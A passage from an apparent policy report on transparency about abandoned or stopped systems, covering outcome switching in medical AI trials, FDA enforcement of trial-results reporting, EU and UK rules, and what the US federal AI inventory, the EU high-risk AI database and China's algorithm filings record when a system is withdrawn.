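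Many registered AI studies have no published results. Informa Connect's *Study raises transparency concerns about clinical trials involving AI* reports that only 101 of the 1,106 completed AI studies in He's registry data had published results. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* searched journals as well as the registry and found results for 30% of AI trials within three years. The figure was 36% for randomised trials alone and 21% when observational studies were included. So publication bias and outcome switching could both affect what doctors read about medical AI, even though the studies are registered.

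*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, rated 16 at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk. The low-risk trials had generally registered their primary measures in advance, and failure to do so was one of several common faults in the high-risk trials.

Researchers testing AI can also switch the system itself. *Advancing Biosensing Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in diagnostic sensors, notes that developers can try many algorithms and ways of preparing the data, then highlight the best result. As with measures, a team that tests ten useless versions of a program on separate groups of patients has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass a 5% test. If a registry entry fixes the measure but not the version, the team can still pick the best version after testing.

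Published trials often leave out information that readers need to judge the results. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of medical trials published up to April 2026, nearly all of them testing large language models. They checked the reports against an extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines for AI. Only 17 reports (23%) gave full details of the version used, including whether it changed during the trial. Only 27 (36%) fully described an analysis of the system's errors or explained why there was none. Ko and colleagues registered their own review in advance, later changed its methods, and published a list of the changes with the reasons for each.

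### Switching in an ordinary deployment

Outside medicine, few organisations publish a plan that anyone could compare with the results. This may be why no case of outcome switching in an ordinary AI deployment seems to be well documented. Publishing a measure of success before the test might have settled the dispute over whether A-cubed, the UK welfare department's prototype for job centre staff, had failed.

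An invented example shows how switching could happen. A benefits agency gets approval to pilot an AI system that recommends whether to grant disability payments. The aim stated in the approval document is to reduce wrongful refusals. A year later, the agency reports that staff now spend 25 minutes on each case instead of 40, and that most of them like the system. It recommends a national launch without mentioning wrongful refusals.

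Every figure in that report could be accurate even if staff saved time by accepting the system's recommendations without reading the file. In that case, the change that made the pilot look successful would also have made it more dangerous. Someone who saw only the final report would have no reason to ask about refusals.

The agency could also keep its original measure in name and change the details. If it counts refusals overturned on appeal, and appeals take nine months, a report after six months will miss most of the errors. It could count only the cases in which staff followed the system's advice, or report only the results from its best office. Ten measures at each of ten offices give 100 comparisons. If these are independent and the system has no effect, the probability that at least one passes a 5% significance test is over 99%. A registry entry that gives the goal only as "improve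 decision-making" would allow all of these choices.

Some changes would be reasonable here too. The agency might realise that many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and switch to a better measure by having experts re-examine a random sample of cases. Outsiders could trust the change if the agency recorded it, with the reason, before anyone had looked at the results.

Switching can also undermine a registry of abandoned systems even if every organisation reports to it. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, the true average was 3.7 serious errors per 1,000 decisions, and a researcher with results from all 28 withdrawn systems would have found it. Now suppose the 21 hospitals that withdrew high-error systems each choose a narrower definition of "serious" after seeing their data, and so report 5 errors per 1,000 instead of 10. The researcher's estimate falls to 2.65, almost the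 same as the 2.67 the researcher would get if 14 of those hospitals had reported nothing.

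## Reporting what was stopped, with reasons, deadlines and penalties

A hospital could register an AI system before using it, clearly define a serious error, and still never publish how many errors the system made. Congress tried to prevent this in medicine with a 2007 mandate to report trial results. Sponsors who miss the deadline face a series of warnings and possible fines, so the mandate's history is probably the best guide to how a duty to report on abandoned AI systems would work.

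### What US law requires

Every trial under the mandate has a "responsible party", normally the sponsor, who must submit the results. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a law firm's guide for sponsors, sets out which trials qualify. The trial must test a drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates. It must also have a US site, be run under the FDA's permission to test an experimental product, or use a product made in the US and exported for research. Phase 1 trials, usually the first small tests in people, and feasibility studies of devices are exempt. The results summary must cover the primary and secondary measures and any adverse events.

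Most registered studies fall outside these conditions. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, estimated that the mandate applied to fewer than 15% of registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the registry had no results for 1,468 trials that these universities had finished more than 13 months earlier. US law required results for only 4 of them.

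For years the law also exempted the trials that most resemble abandoned AI systems. The FDA (2024) told campaigners in a letter that sponsors need not report results for a trial that ended before 18 January 2017 if the agency has not approved the product. Companies could therefore keep results private for drugs they gave up on in 2016 but not for drugs that reached the market, so the results posted from that period would mostly cover products that survived.

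Results are generally due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary measure. This deadline applies even if a trial stopped early. But according to Califf and colleagues, a company seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an old one, can delay results for up to two years after that date. Any sponsor can ask for an extension for good cause, or for a waiver.

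Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, review the quality of what sponsors submit, and an incomplete submission does not count as reporting results. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company that had tested a treatment for nausea in pregnant teenagers. Duchesnay had entered results in June 2022 but never completed the submission, so the FDA still regarded the results as missing.

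### From a warning to a fine

The letter to Duchesnay was a *pre-notice of noncompliance*, the first formal warning. In it, the FDA asked the company to reply within 30 days, after which the agency would review the case again. If the agency then decides that a sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a *notice of noncompliance*, and the sponsor has 30 more days to correct the violation.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one case, plus up to $10,000 for every further day that the violation continues. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centres, puts the daily maximum at $14,724 when adjusted for inflation, or about $5.4 million for a year. Sponsors can also lose federal grants, and the government can seek an injunction or prosecute.

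The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first warning. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts the formal warnings. The table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page has a column for fines.

| Step | How often the FDA has used it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Informal reminder | More than 2,200 companies and researchers | One mailing, March 2026 |
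| Pre-notice | 232 | 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice | 8 | 2021 to July 2026 |
| Fine | 0 | To July 2026 |

Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported in November that the agency had written to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October. Duchesnay had already received its pre-notice, so the October letter was probably a formal notice. If so, the FDA took about seven months to go from pre-notice to formal notice.

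In the 2024 letter, the FDA explained why it does so little of this. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, had asked it to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, compared with an average of about 18. The FDA refused, saying that no software could reliably tell which trials fell under the mandate, so staff had to check confidential files by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must gather evidence and witnesses and prove its case, if necessary before a judge, and the sponsor can appeal twice. The same staff time could go to work that affects public health more directly, such as following up inspections.

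These are fair reasons for not fining every late sponsor, but they don't explain why the FDA had never fined one. The agency did accept another of UAEM's requests and began to publish its pre-notices, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes. A sponsor therefore now risks some embarrassment at the first formal step.

### How many trials still lack results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) within the year allowed, and 64% by the time of the check. Companies did better than universities. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that DeVito's team and an earlier study both found lower compliance for trials funded by US government bodies.

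That finding is awkward for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it can withhold grants, which is a simpler penalty than the FDA has available. A 2022 federal audit concluded that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded met the reporting rules. The NIH has since sent grant holders more than 300 letters about possible violations.

Compliance seemed to have improved by October 2023, when a public tracker cited in the drug safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills showed 15,095 of 19,429 trials (77.7%) as compliant. But in April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the mandate had no results in the registry. Two weeks earlier, it had sent reminders to the companies and researchers behind more than 3,000 trials.

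The 78% and 70% figures do not show that compliance fell, because the tracker works from public data, while the FDA can consult confidential files to decide which trials count. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. The rise between 2019 and 2023 is also partly a result of the method, because a trial that reports three years late is first counted as missing and later as reported.

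According to Citeline, which sells services to trial sponsors, the reminders also seem to have reached some sponsors who had a valid delay or whose results were still in quality review.

People disagree about why results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA law, think deliberate concealment is uncommon. In their experience, somebody misses a deadline or leaves the organisation, nobody knows whose job it is to report, or the sponsor no longer exists. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say many sponsors don't know about the duty or forget it while preparing a journal article.

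Sponsors' lawyers would be expected to blame forgetfulness rather than concealment, but Makary did not break down the missing trials either. The disagreement matters because if sponsors simply forgot, the evidence would be less distorted and a reminder would fix much of the problem.

The mandate seems to work best when sponsors need something from the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements and for all 41 later trials. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published in a journal and 7 appeared in misleading articles. All 6 later trials without a positive result were published in journals, 1 of them in a misleading article.

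Six trials are too few to prove much about publication. The perfect record on posting results is more convincing. A likely reason for that record is that companies applying for approval must, as McDermott notes, certify that they have met the reporting rules. A company that abandons a drug never has to apply, so this pressure is weakest for the products that fail.

### Whether warnings work

Califf and colleagues call the FDA's step-by-step warnings "very effective" for the trials that receive them. They give no figures and cite an earlier article by Califf, *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, published while he was running the agency.

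The enforcement record is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The FDA followed 232 pre-notices with only 8 notices, or about 3%. Many sponsors must have responded to the first letter, but the FDA may also have failed to pursue some cases. UAEM obtained the agency's correspondence through freedom of information requests and found long gaps between missed deadlines and the first warning.

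By December 2023 the FDA had resolved all five notices it had issued. Its table now lists response letters for six notices, dated 108 to 304 days after the notice. Sponsors may have submitted their results well before those letters. Daily fines can start after 30 days, but the agency does not seem to have needed them to settle these cases.

A better test would send warnings to a random half of late sponsors. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) did this with ordinary emails in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. They emailed the people responsible for about half of 379 trials with overdue results. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the emailed group had results in the registry, compared with 14% of the others. The emails cost almost nothing and increased reporting, but about three quarters of the trials in the emailed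 group still had no results posted.

### Naming late sponsors in public

The FDA did not publish a running list of late trials, so the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built one. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, and ranks sponsors by their record. It also totals the fines the US government could have imposed and compares them with the fines the government has collected.

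The tracker went online in February 2018, but DeVito and colleagues found no improvement in compliance between July 2018 and September 2019.

A similar tracker for Europe came out of *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, a 2018 study that found that half of the trials due to report results on the EU's older register had not done so. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the register, then began emailing investigators whose results were overdue. The share of due trials with results rose from 49.5% in early 2018 to 83.6% a few years later, although regulators had no power at the time to fine late sponsors.

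The tracker's effect is hard to separate from that of the emails, and campaigners were pressing universities and governments at the same time. The improvement was too large to be a continuation of the earlier trend, since in the 2018 study the odds of reporting rose by only about 5% with each later year of trials. National regulators probably contributed too. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* reports that six were contacting late sponsors, which the campaign group TranspariMED called "remarkably successful", and that four others seemed to be doing little or nothing.

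The contrast with the early US figures suggests that a public list achieves more when an official body contacts the people on it. A list also needs accurate data. The 2018 study found so many errors and contradictions in the European register that nobody could tell whether some trials were late.

### Newer laws in the EU and the UK

The EU replaced its old rules on drug trials in 2022. Sponsors of trials under the new regulation must submit a summary of results, with a version for the general public, normally within a year of the trial's end. Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022) found that regulators in seven major EU countries could now fine sponsors up to €250,000, but only over trials that started after January 2022.

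Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes the first check of the new system, a study of the first 234 trials whose results fell due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no meaningful results for the other 98 (42%). Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED and led the study, also found 47 documents posted as results that omitted at least one primary measure, the number of participants, or both. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited anyone.

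Six months later, trial reporting looked much better. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that the EMA now publishes the share of due trials without results, which is below 10%. Sponsors receive automatic reminders before and after the deadline.

Some of the improvement may come from how the EMA counts. Regulators do not seem to check the contents of the documents sponsors upload, so an empty report could be counted as a reported result. The agency also knows which sponsors have extensions, while outsiders usually don't. This may be why an independent dashboard that a team in Poland is building shows a different compliance rate from the EMA's. But sponsors also had six more months and several reminders, so much of the improvement could be real.

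Responsibility for enforcement is divided. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), written after 20 health groups complained about missing results, explains that member states supervise trials, the European Commission oversees the law and the EMA maintains the registry. The body that can impose fines may therefore lack the information it needs. One national regulator told TranspariMED that it could not identify the overdue trials in its own country, a problem the EMA has since fixed. In May 2026 Bruckner was still asking when a national regulator would impose the first fine. Funders may act sooner, since TranspariMED has also reported a French ministry cutting funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials.

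The UK's new clinical trial regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. They legally require sponsors to register drug trials publicly, publish a summary of results within 12 months of a trial's end, and offer participants a plain-language summary. A trial that ended on the day the rules began would have until April 2027 to report, so there are no meaningful compliance figures yet.

### Trials that stop early

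A trial that stops early is the closest medical equivalent of an abandoned AI system. ClinicalTrials.gov has three labels for such trials, and one conflicts with the AI terms used here.

| Registry status | What happened to the trial | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Terminated | It stopped early after enrolling participants and will not resume | Withdrawn system |
| Withdrawn | It stopped before enrolling anyone | Cancelled system |
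| Suspended | It stopped but may resume | System switched off during an investigation |

A "withdrawn" trial corresponds to a cancelled AI system because nobody ever received the treatment, so there are no results to report. If a trial is terminated after it has begun treating people, its sponsor must submit a summary of the results if the mandate applies.

A sponsor who chooses any of the three labels must explain why the trial stopped, in a free-text field of up to 250 characters. Sponsors have 30 days to update the registry after a trial's status changes, but some take longer. *Computerized monitoring of COVID-19 trials, studies and registries in ClinicalTrials.gov registry* found 106 studies that were still listed as under way or yet to start after their stated completion date, including 20 listed as not yet recruiting. Only 12 were more than 30 days past that date, so this was mostly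 a short lag in the early months of the pandemic.

To find out how often trials stop early, researchers need a list that includes unpublished trials. *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials* (Kasenda et al., 2014) used the files of six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada to follow 1,017 randomised trials that the committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Researchers had discontinued 253 (25%), most often because they could not recruit enough participants.

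The committees had authority over the trials they had approved, but researchers told them about only 38% of the discontinuations. About 55% of the discontinued trials remained unpublished, compared with 34% of completed trials, so a reader of medical journals would have underestimated how often trials are discontinued.

More recent figures are similar. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covered trials of drugs already on the market. Of the 300 that had ended by July 2018, sponsors had terminated 82 (27%). This probably overstates the true rate, since many other trials were still running and terminated trials end sooner. Sponsors had posted results for 68% of the 300, usually after the one-year deadline.

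*Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) examined what the results-reporting mandate had revealed about stopped trials. By February 2013 the registry had results for 7,646 trials, of which 905 (12%) were terminated. The next table shows where a reader could have found data on the primary measure.

| Why the trial stopped | Trials | Data in the registry | Data in a journal |
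|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from the trial itself, such as harm or lack of benefit | 193 | 91% | 46% |
| Any other reason, or none given | 712 | about 66% | about 15% |
| All terminated trials | 905 | 72% | 22% |

The registry had usable data on more than three times as many of these trials as the journals did. This is the strongest evidence that withdrawal entries with results would add information that voluntary publication does not. However, the comparison overstates the registry's advantage because Williams and colleagues included only trials that had posted results, which excluded every sponsor who ignored the duty to post them. Even among the included trials, more than a quarter had no data on the primary measure. A trial that stops after enrolling four people may have nothing useful to report, and the same would be true of an AI pilot that ended in its first week.

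The rules for trials that stop early can confuse sponsors too. Bruckner sums up what sponsors must report as "it's complicated", and the EMA recently expanded its guidance on the subject.

### What one line about the reason can reveal

The free-text reasons are short but have proved useful. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, collected them for 28,561 stopped trials. They trained a language model on reasons that people had already sorted by hand, then used it to classify the rest. Poor recruitment was the most common reason, and only about one trial in ten had stopped because the treatment did not work or was unsafe.

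The researchers then looked at the biology behind each trial. Most drugs act on a particular protein, and genetic studies can show whether people with unusual versions of the gene for that protein are more or less prone to the disease. Trials without such evidence were more likely to stop because the drug did not work. Some trials were more likely to stop for safety reasons if the gene was active in many parts of the body or if harmful changes to it were rare in the population, which suggests that people need the gene to work properly.

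A company choosing its next drug could use these findings, although no single sponsor had enough failed trials to discover them. They also help check whether sponsors gave honest reasons. If sponsors had written "lack of efficacy" at random, those trials would not have differed from others in their genetic evidence. For AI, a researcher might link the reasons for thousands of withdrawals to the type of model, the quality of the data or the supplier. That would help an engineer planning a new system, even if each entry was only a line long.

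Many sponsors explain a stopped trial with something like "business decision", which can cover very different events. One company might stop a promising trial because it has run out of money. Another might stop because poor early results convinced it that the drug would never sell. Both could truthfully call this a business decision, but only the second has learned something about its drug that other companies and patients would want to know.

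When reasons are vague or missing, we can estimate only a range, as with the missing results in the example of the 100 hospitals. In the study by Williams and colleagues, 193 of the 905 trials stopped because of their own findings, and 93 gave no reason. Even if every stated reason was complete, the true share that stopped because of their findings is between 21% and 32%. If some of the "business decisions" also followed bad results, the top of the range is higher.

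Struggling hedge funds that left a database without a clear reason did badly afterward, so it would be unwise to assume that vague answers are harmless on average. A sponsor with disappointing data has a similar motive to be vague.

Requiring sponsors to post results is the best protection against this. If a sponsor writes "business decision" but must also post the data on the primary measure, a reader can see whether the treatment was working when the trial stopped. The reason field is much less informative for trials outside the mandate, where it may be all the sponsor discloses.

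### What would carry over to AI

The FDA's first difficulty is working out who owes a report. Its registry contains more than 500,000 studies, most of them outside the mandate, and staff have to consult confidential files to identify the ones it covers. A law on AI systems with many exemptions would create the same problem. Copying the exemption for Phase 1 trials would be particularly bad because it would excuse pilots, and organisations withdraw many systems at that stage. A simpler rule would require a withdrawal entry for every registered system when it stops, so a regulator could find late entries by comparing dates.

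Somebody also has to be responsible for the report after the project ends. Califf and colleagues say that the FDA may decide not to pursue a case when the responsible party has gone out of business. In AI this would happen often, because a start-up may close within months if its only product fails. The organisation that used the product is more likely to survive. If a hospital had to file the withdrawal entry for its patient-sorting system, it would still have to do so if the supplier went bankrupt. The registry would need to record the responsible person's position as well as their name, because the manager who ran the pilot may have left by the time the report is due.

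The European figures suggest that a regulator can achieve a lot with a list and regular emails, before it fines anyone. But it also has to check what the documents contain, or organisations can satisfy the duty with files that have no results in them. Drug companies also expect to need a medical regulator's approval again, which gives medical regulators leverage that most AI regulators would lack. An organisation that has just abandoned its only AI system may need nothing from a regulator, so the threat of a fine would have to be credible.

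## What existing AI registries record when a system is withdrawn

The United States lists the AI that its federal agencies use, China requires some online services to file their algorithms, and the EU is building a database of AI systems it considers high-risk. All three registries can record that a system has stopped, but none requires the owner to tell the public why it stopped or how well it had worked.

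### Who must report to the US federal inventory

US agencies began listing their AI under an executive order issued near the end of Donald Trump's first term, and Congress later required the listing by law. Each entry describes a "use case", a specific task for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the entries every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit them and until 28 January 2026 to publish them.

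Agencies must list AI that is in development, in a pilot, in full operation or retired. Listing projects in development comes close to prospective registration, since nobody yet knows how well they will work. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), nearly 60% of the uses in the inventory with a recorded stage had not gone beyond a pilot.

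OMB lets agencies withhold an entry from the public for legal reasons, such as the exemptions in freedom of information law, but not to conceal inefficiency or "to prevent embarrassment". An agency can't leave a chatbot off the public list just because it failed badly.

However, many systems never enter the inventory. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems and most basic and applied research. For 20 common uses of commercial software, such as summarising reports or writing code, an agency only has to confirm that it uses AI in these ways, unless the use is high-impact. Brookings notes that the inventory also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

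The annual schedule creates another gap. A use counts as retired only if the agency reported it in the previous year's inventory and has since discontinued it. A pilot that runs from February to October starts too late for one inventory and ends before the next, so the agency never has to list it. Many of the worst systems probably never get past a short pilot.

A single entry can also cover many deployments. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could probably report a system used in all of its hospitals nationwide as one entry. If some of the hospitals then stopped using it, the entry would still correctly describe the system as deployed.

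### What a retired entry leaves out

After an agency stops an AI use, it must list the entry as retired in one more inventory. It can then drop the entry, but it must never reuse the identification number. Anyone who wants a longer history has to collect each year's inventory while the old files are still online.

OMB's list of possible fields covers the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its supplier, its training data and the date when operation or the pilot began. It has no field for the date the operation or pilot ended, the reason it ended or the results. The closest field to a measure of success is the one for expected benefits. An agency can enter something as vague as "faster processing" there and never has to report whether it achieved those benefits.

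The word "retired" also doesn't show how far a system got. OMB applies it both to uses that agencies discontinued during development and to those they discontinued in operation. The label replaces the system's stage in the same field, so a reader who wants to know whether a retired system was ever in use would look for a start date or go back to the previous year's entry.

Agencies must answer further questions about risk for high-impact uses, broadly those where the AI's output is the principal basis for an important decision or action. These questions apply only to fully deployed uses, so pilots are exempt, and retired systems seem to be too. Most of the questions are multiple-choice and concern procedures, such as whether the agency tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal its decisions. An agency could answer yes to all of them for a system with a high error rate. Brookings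 found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

Researchers can't use the inventory to calculate survivorship bias because it doesn't give harm rates for the systems that stopped or for those that continued. It does give a rough idea of the share that stopped.

The lack of a recorded reason for retirement will probably matter more in the next inventory. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 25 mentions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Trump administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. If agencies retire these uses, the entries will look just like those for systems retired because they made dangerous mistakes, and readers won't be able to tell which retirements bias estimates of harm.

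### How many uses agencies retired

Roughly 9% of the 3,611 entries for 2025, or about 325, were retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Redden and colleagues' search of several countries found only 61 cases of abandonment, including bans. Many of the 325 may be minor office tools, but the entries, though thin, still show far more abandonment than news reports do.

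By definition, every retired use was in the 2024 inventory, so the share of uses that agencies gave up in a year is better measured against that inventory's 2,133 entries, which gives about 15% rather than 9%. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 2024 entries were already retired and some agencies may have dropped entries without marking them as retired.

If agencies retired 15% of their running AI uses each year, most of the retired uses would soon disappear from the current inventory. Of 100 uses running at the start, 44 would still be running after five years and about 8 would be listed as newly retired. The other 48 could be missing from the latest inventory, even if every agency had followed the rules.

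The inventory as a whole is growing quickly, though reports differ on the increase from 2024 to 2025. GovExec calculated a rise of 105%, FedScoop nearly 70% and Brookings 69%. All three agree on the 2025 total, but GovExec compared it with 1,757 entries for 2024, while the lower figures match the fuller 2024 count of 2,133.

Some of this growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. The Department of Energy attributed a rise in its total in 2023 to clearer rules on research. Its total then fell in 2024 and rose again to 340 in 2025. Agencies may also remove entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, so a drop in an agency's total is poor evidence that it has abandoned any AI systems.

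The identification numbers are meant for following individual systems from year to year, which would solve this problem. But agencies may delete the numbers from their public inventories, and FedScoop reports that some do not maintain them. The government-wide lists for 2023 and 2024 also left them out.

Brookings had to match entries by agency and name instead, and could do so for just over 1,000 uses, about half of the 2024 inventory. If agencies had kept the same names and followed the rules, nearly all of the 2024 entries should have reappeared in 2025 as active or retired. Agencies may have renamed, merged, reclassified or dropped the unmatched entries.

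The losses include some of the most sensitive systems. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting people's rights or safety. Brookings' figures imply that it could match only 207 of them, leaving 144 (41%) that an outsider can't easily trace. Most are probably still running under other names, but a researcher studying the harm done by government AI would want to know about the rest.

### Changes around the April 2026 deadline

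Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact AI uses or end those uses. In principle, this could have revealed which systems could not meet a basic standard. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label, which meant the requirement no longer applied.

An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but then had to tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons. An agency has to explain less when it retires a system.

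Agencies had already removed risk labels from some systems before the deadline. Of the 207 flagged uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including software that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

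Some of these changes may have been correct. The Biden administration's definition covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed it to AI that is the principal basis for a decision. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI meets that test when it informs a human. Friedler thinks the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

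FedScoop doesn't report how many systems the agencies stopped to meet the deadline. Those systems should appear as retired in the next inventory, but the entries won't show that a missing safeguard was the reason.

Information can also disappear while a system is still running. Friedler pointed out that Veterans Affairs had described its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. The loss is significant because the department has 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. OMB posts the combined inventory on GitHub, which stores earlier versions of files, so outsiders can recover some of what changed, but an edit to an agency's own web page may leave no trace.

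### What the EU database will contain

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes between a *provider*, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it. Article 49 requires providers to register most kinds of high-risk system before putting them on the market or into service. They must also register a system from a high-risk field that they have judged not to be high-risk. Public authorities must register as deployers before they use a high-risk system, but private companies do not have to.

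The duty covers systems that a company builds for its own use, as well as products on sale. Recruitment is one of the high-risk fields, so if Amazon had built its hiring tool for use in the EU under this law, it would have had to register the tool before its recruiters began using it. Amazon could still have argued, as it did to Reuters, that the recruiters never really used the tool.

Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The public therefore will not see entries for much of policing, the field that dominates Redden and colleagues' list of abandoned government systems. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

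The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires each entry to state whether a system is on the market or in service, is no longer so, or has been recalled. Providers must keep this status up to date, but the entry has no field for the date of the change, the reason or any results. A recall at least suggests that something went wrong, whereas "no longer placed on the market" could mean, for example, that a start-up ran out of money or that a company found its product was harming people.

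The annex also sets no period after which a provider may delete an entry. Entries are presumably meant to stay, since a status for discontinued systems would otherwise be of little use.

Public deployers give contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of their assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and, where relevant, data protection. They must keep this information up to date, but the form has no status field for recording that they have stopped using the system.

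The database could therefore have no record that the 28 hospitals in the earlier example stopped using the patient-sorting system, since the provider would still have it on the market. Public hospitals among the 28 might edit or delete their entries, and private hospitals would never have had any.

The EU AI Act's testing rules come closer to requiring a withdrawal entry. A provider may test a high-risk system in real conditions before launch, and *Annex IX* requires an entry for each test, with a summary of the test plan and information on any suspension or termination. This would capture failed pilots that most registries miss. However, the annex does not require results, and Article 71 makes these entries public only if the provider consents. Without that consent, regulators would learn that a test had ended early but hospitals considering a similar product would not, much as drug regulators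 knew about the unpublished paroxetine trials before doctors did.

### When EU registration begins

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but registration is in another section of that chapter. Registration therefore seems to keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline still gives.

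The EU database for high-risk AI systems does not exist yet. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the European Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. Henning added that companies might still have a legal duty to register from August 2026, because lawmakers had not postponed the article that creates that duty. The rules that define a high-risk system, however, are in one of the postponed sections. In practice, registration will probably start in late 2027 at the earliest.

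The amendment also shortened the entry for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. It kept the status field but removed the summary of the grounds for that judgement and the list of EU countries where the system is available. The stated purpose was to reduce costs for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers must still document their assessment and show it to national authorities on request. But the public will find it harder to question the judgement, and will not be able to see when a provider has withdrawn a system from one country while still selling it in others.

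Systems already in use are a larger gap. The Act does not cover those on the market before the high-risk rules apply unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could use an existing hiring tool until 2029 and then abandon it because it discriminated, without anyone ever registering it. The medical journal editors avoided this problem in 2005 by requiring trials already under way to register within a few months of the new rule.

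### Cancelling a filing in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, set a deadline for reporting that a service has stopped. They are available in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). They cover online services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise or rank it, filter searches, or make decisions such as which worker gets a job. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file, which roughly means those that could influence or organise large numbers of people.

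A provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment, and the authorities publish it once they accept it. This is close to prospective registration, because 10 working days is too short for a provider to learn much about how its service will turn out. However, a service that closes within days of its launch might never appear in the registry.

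When a service ends, the provider has 20 working days to cancel its filing. If it doesn't, the authorities cancel the filing themselves. They can also warn a provider that breaks the filing rules and order it to correct the violation. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can impose a fine of between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The US inventory guidance contains no comparable penalty for an agency that forgets to mark a system as retired.

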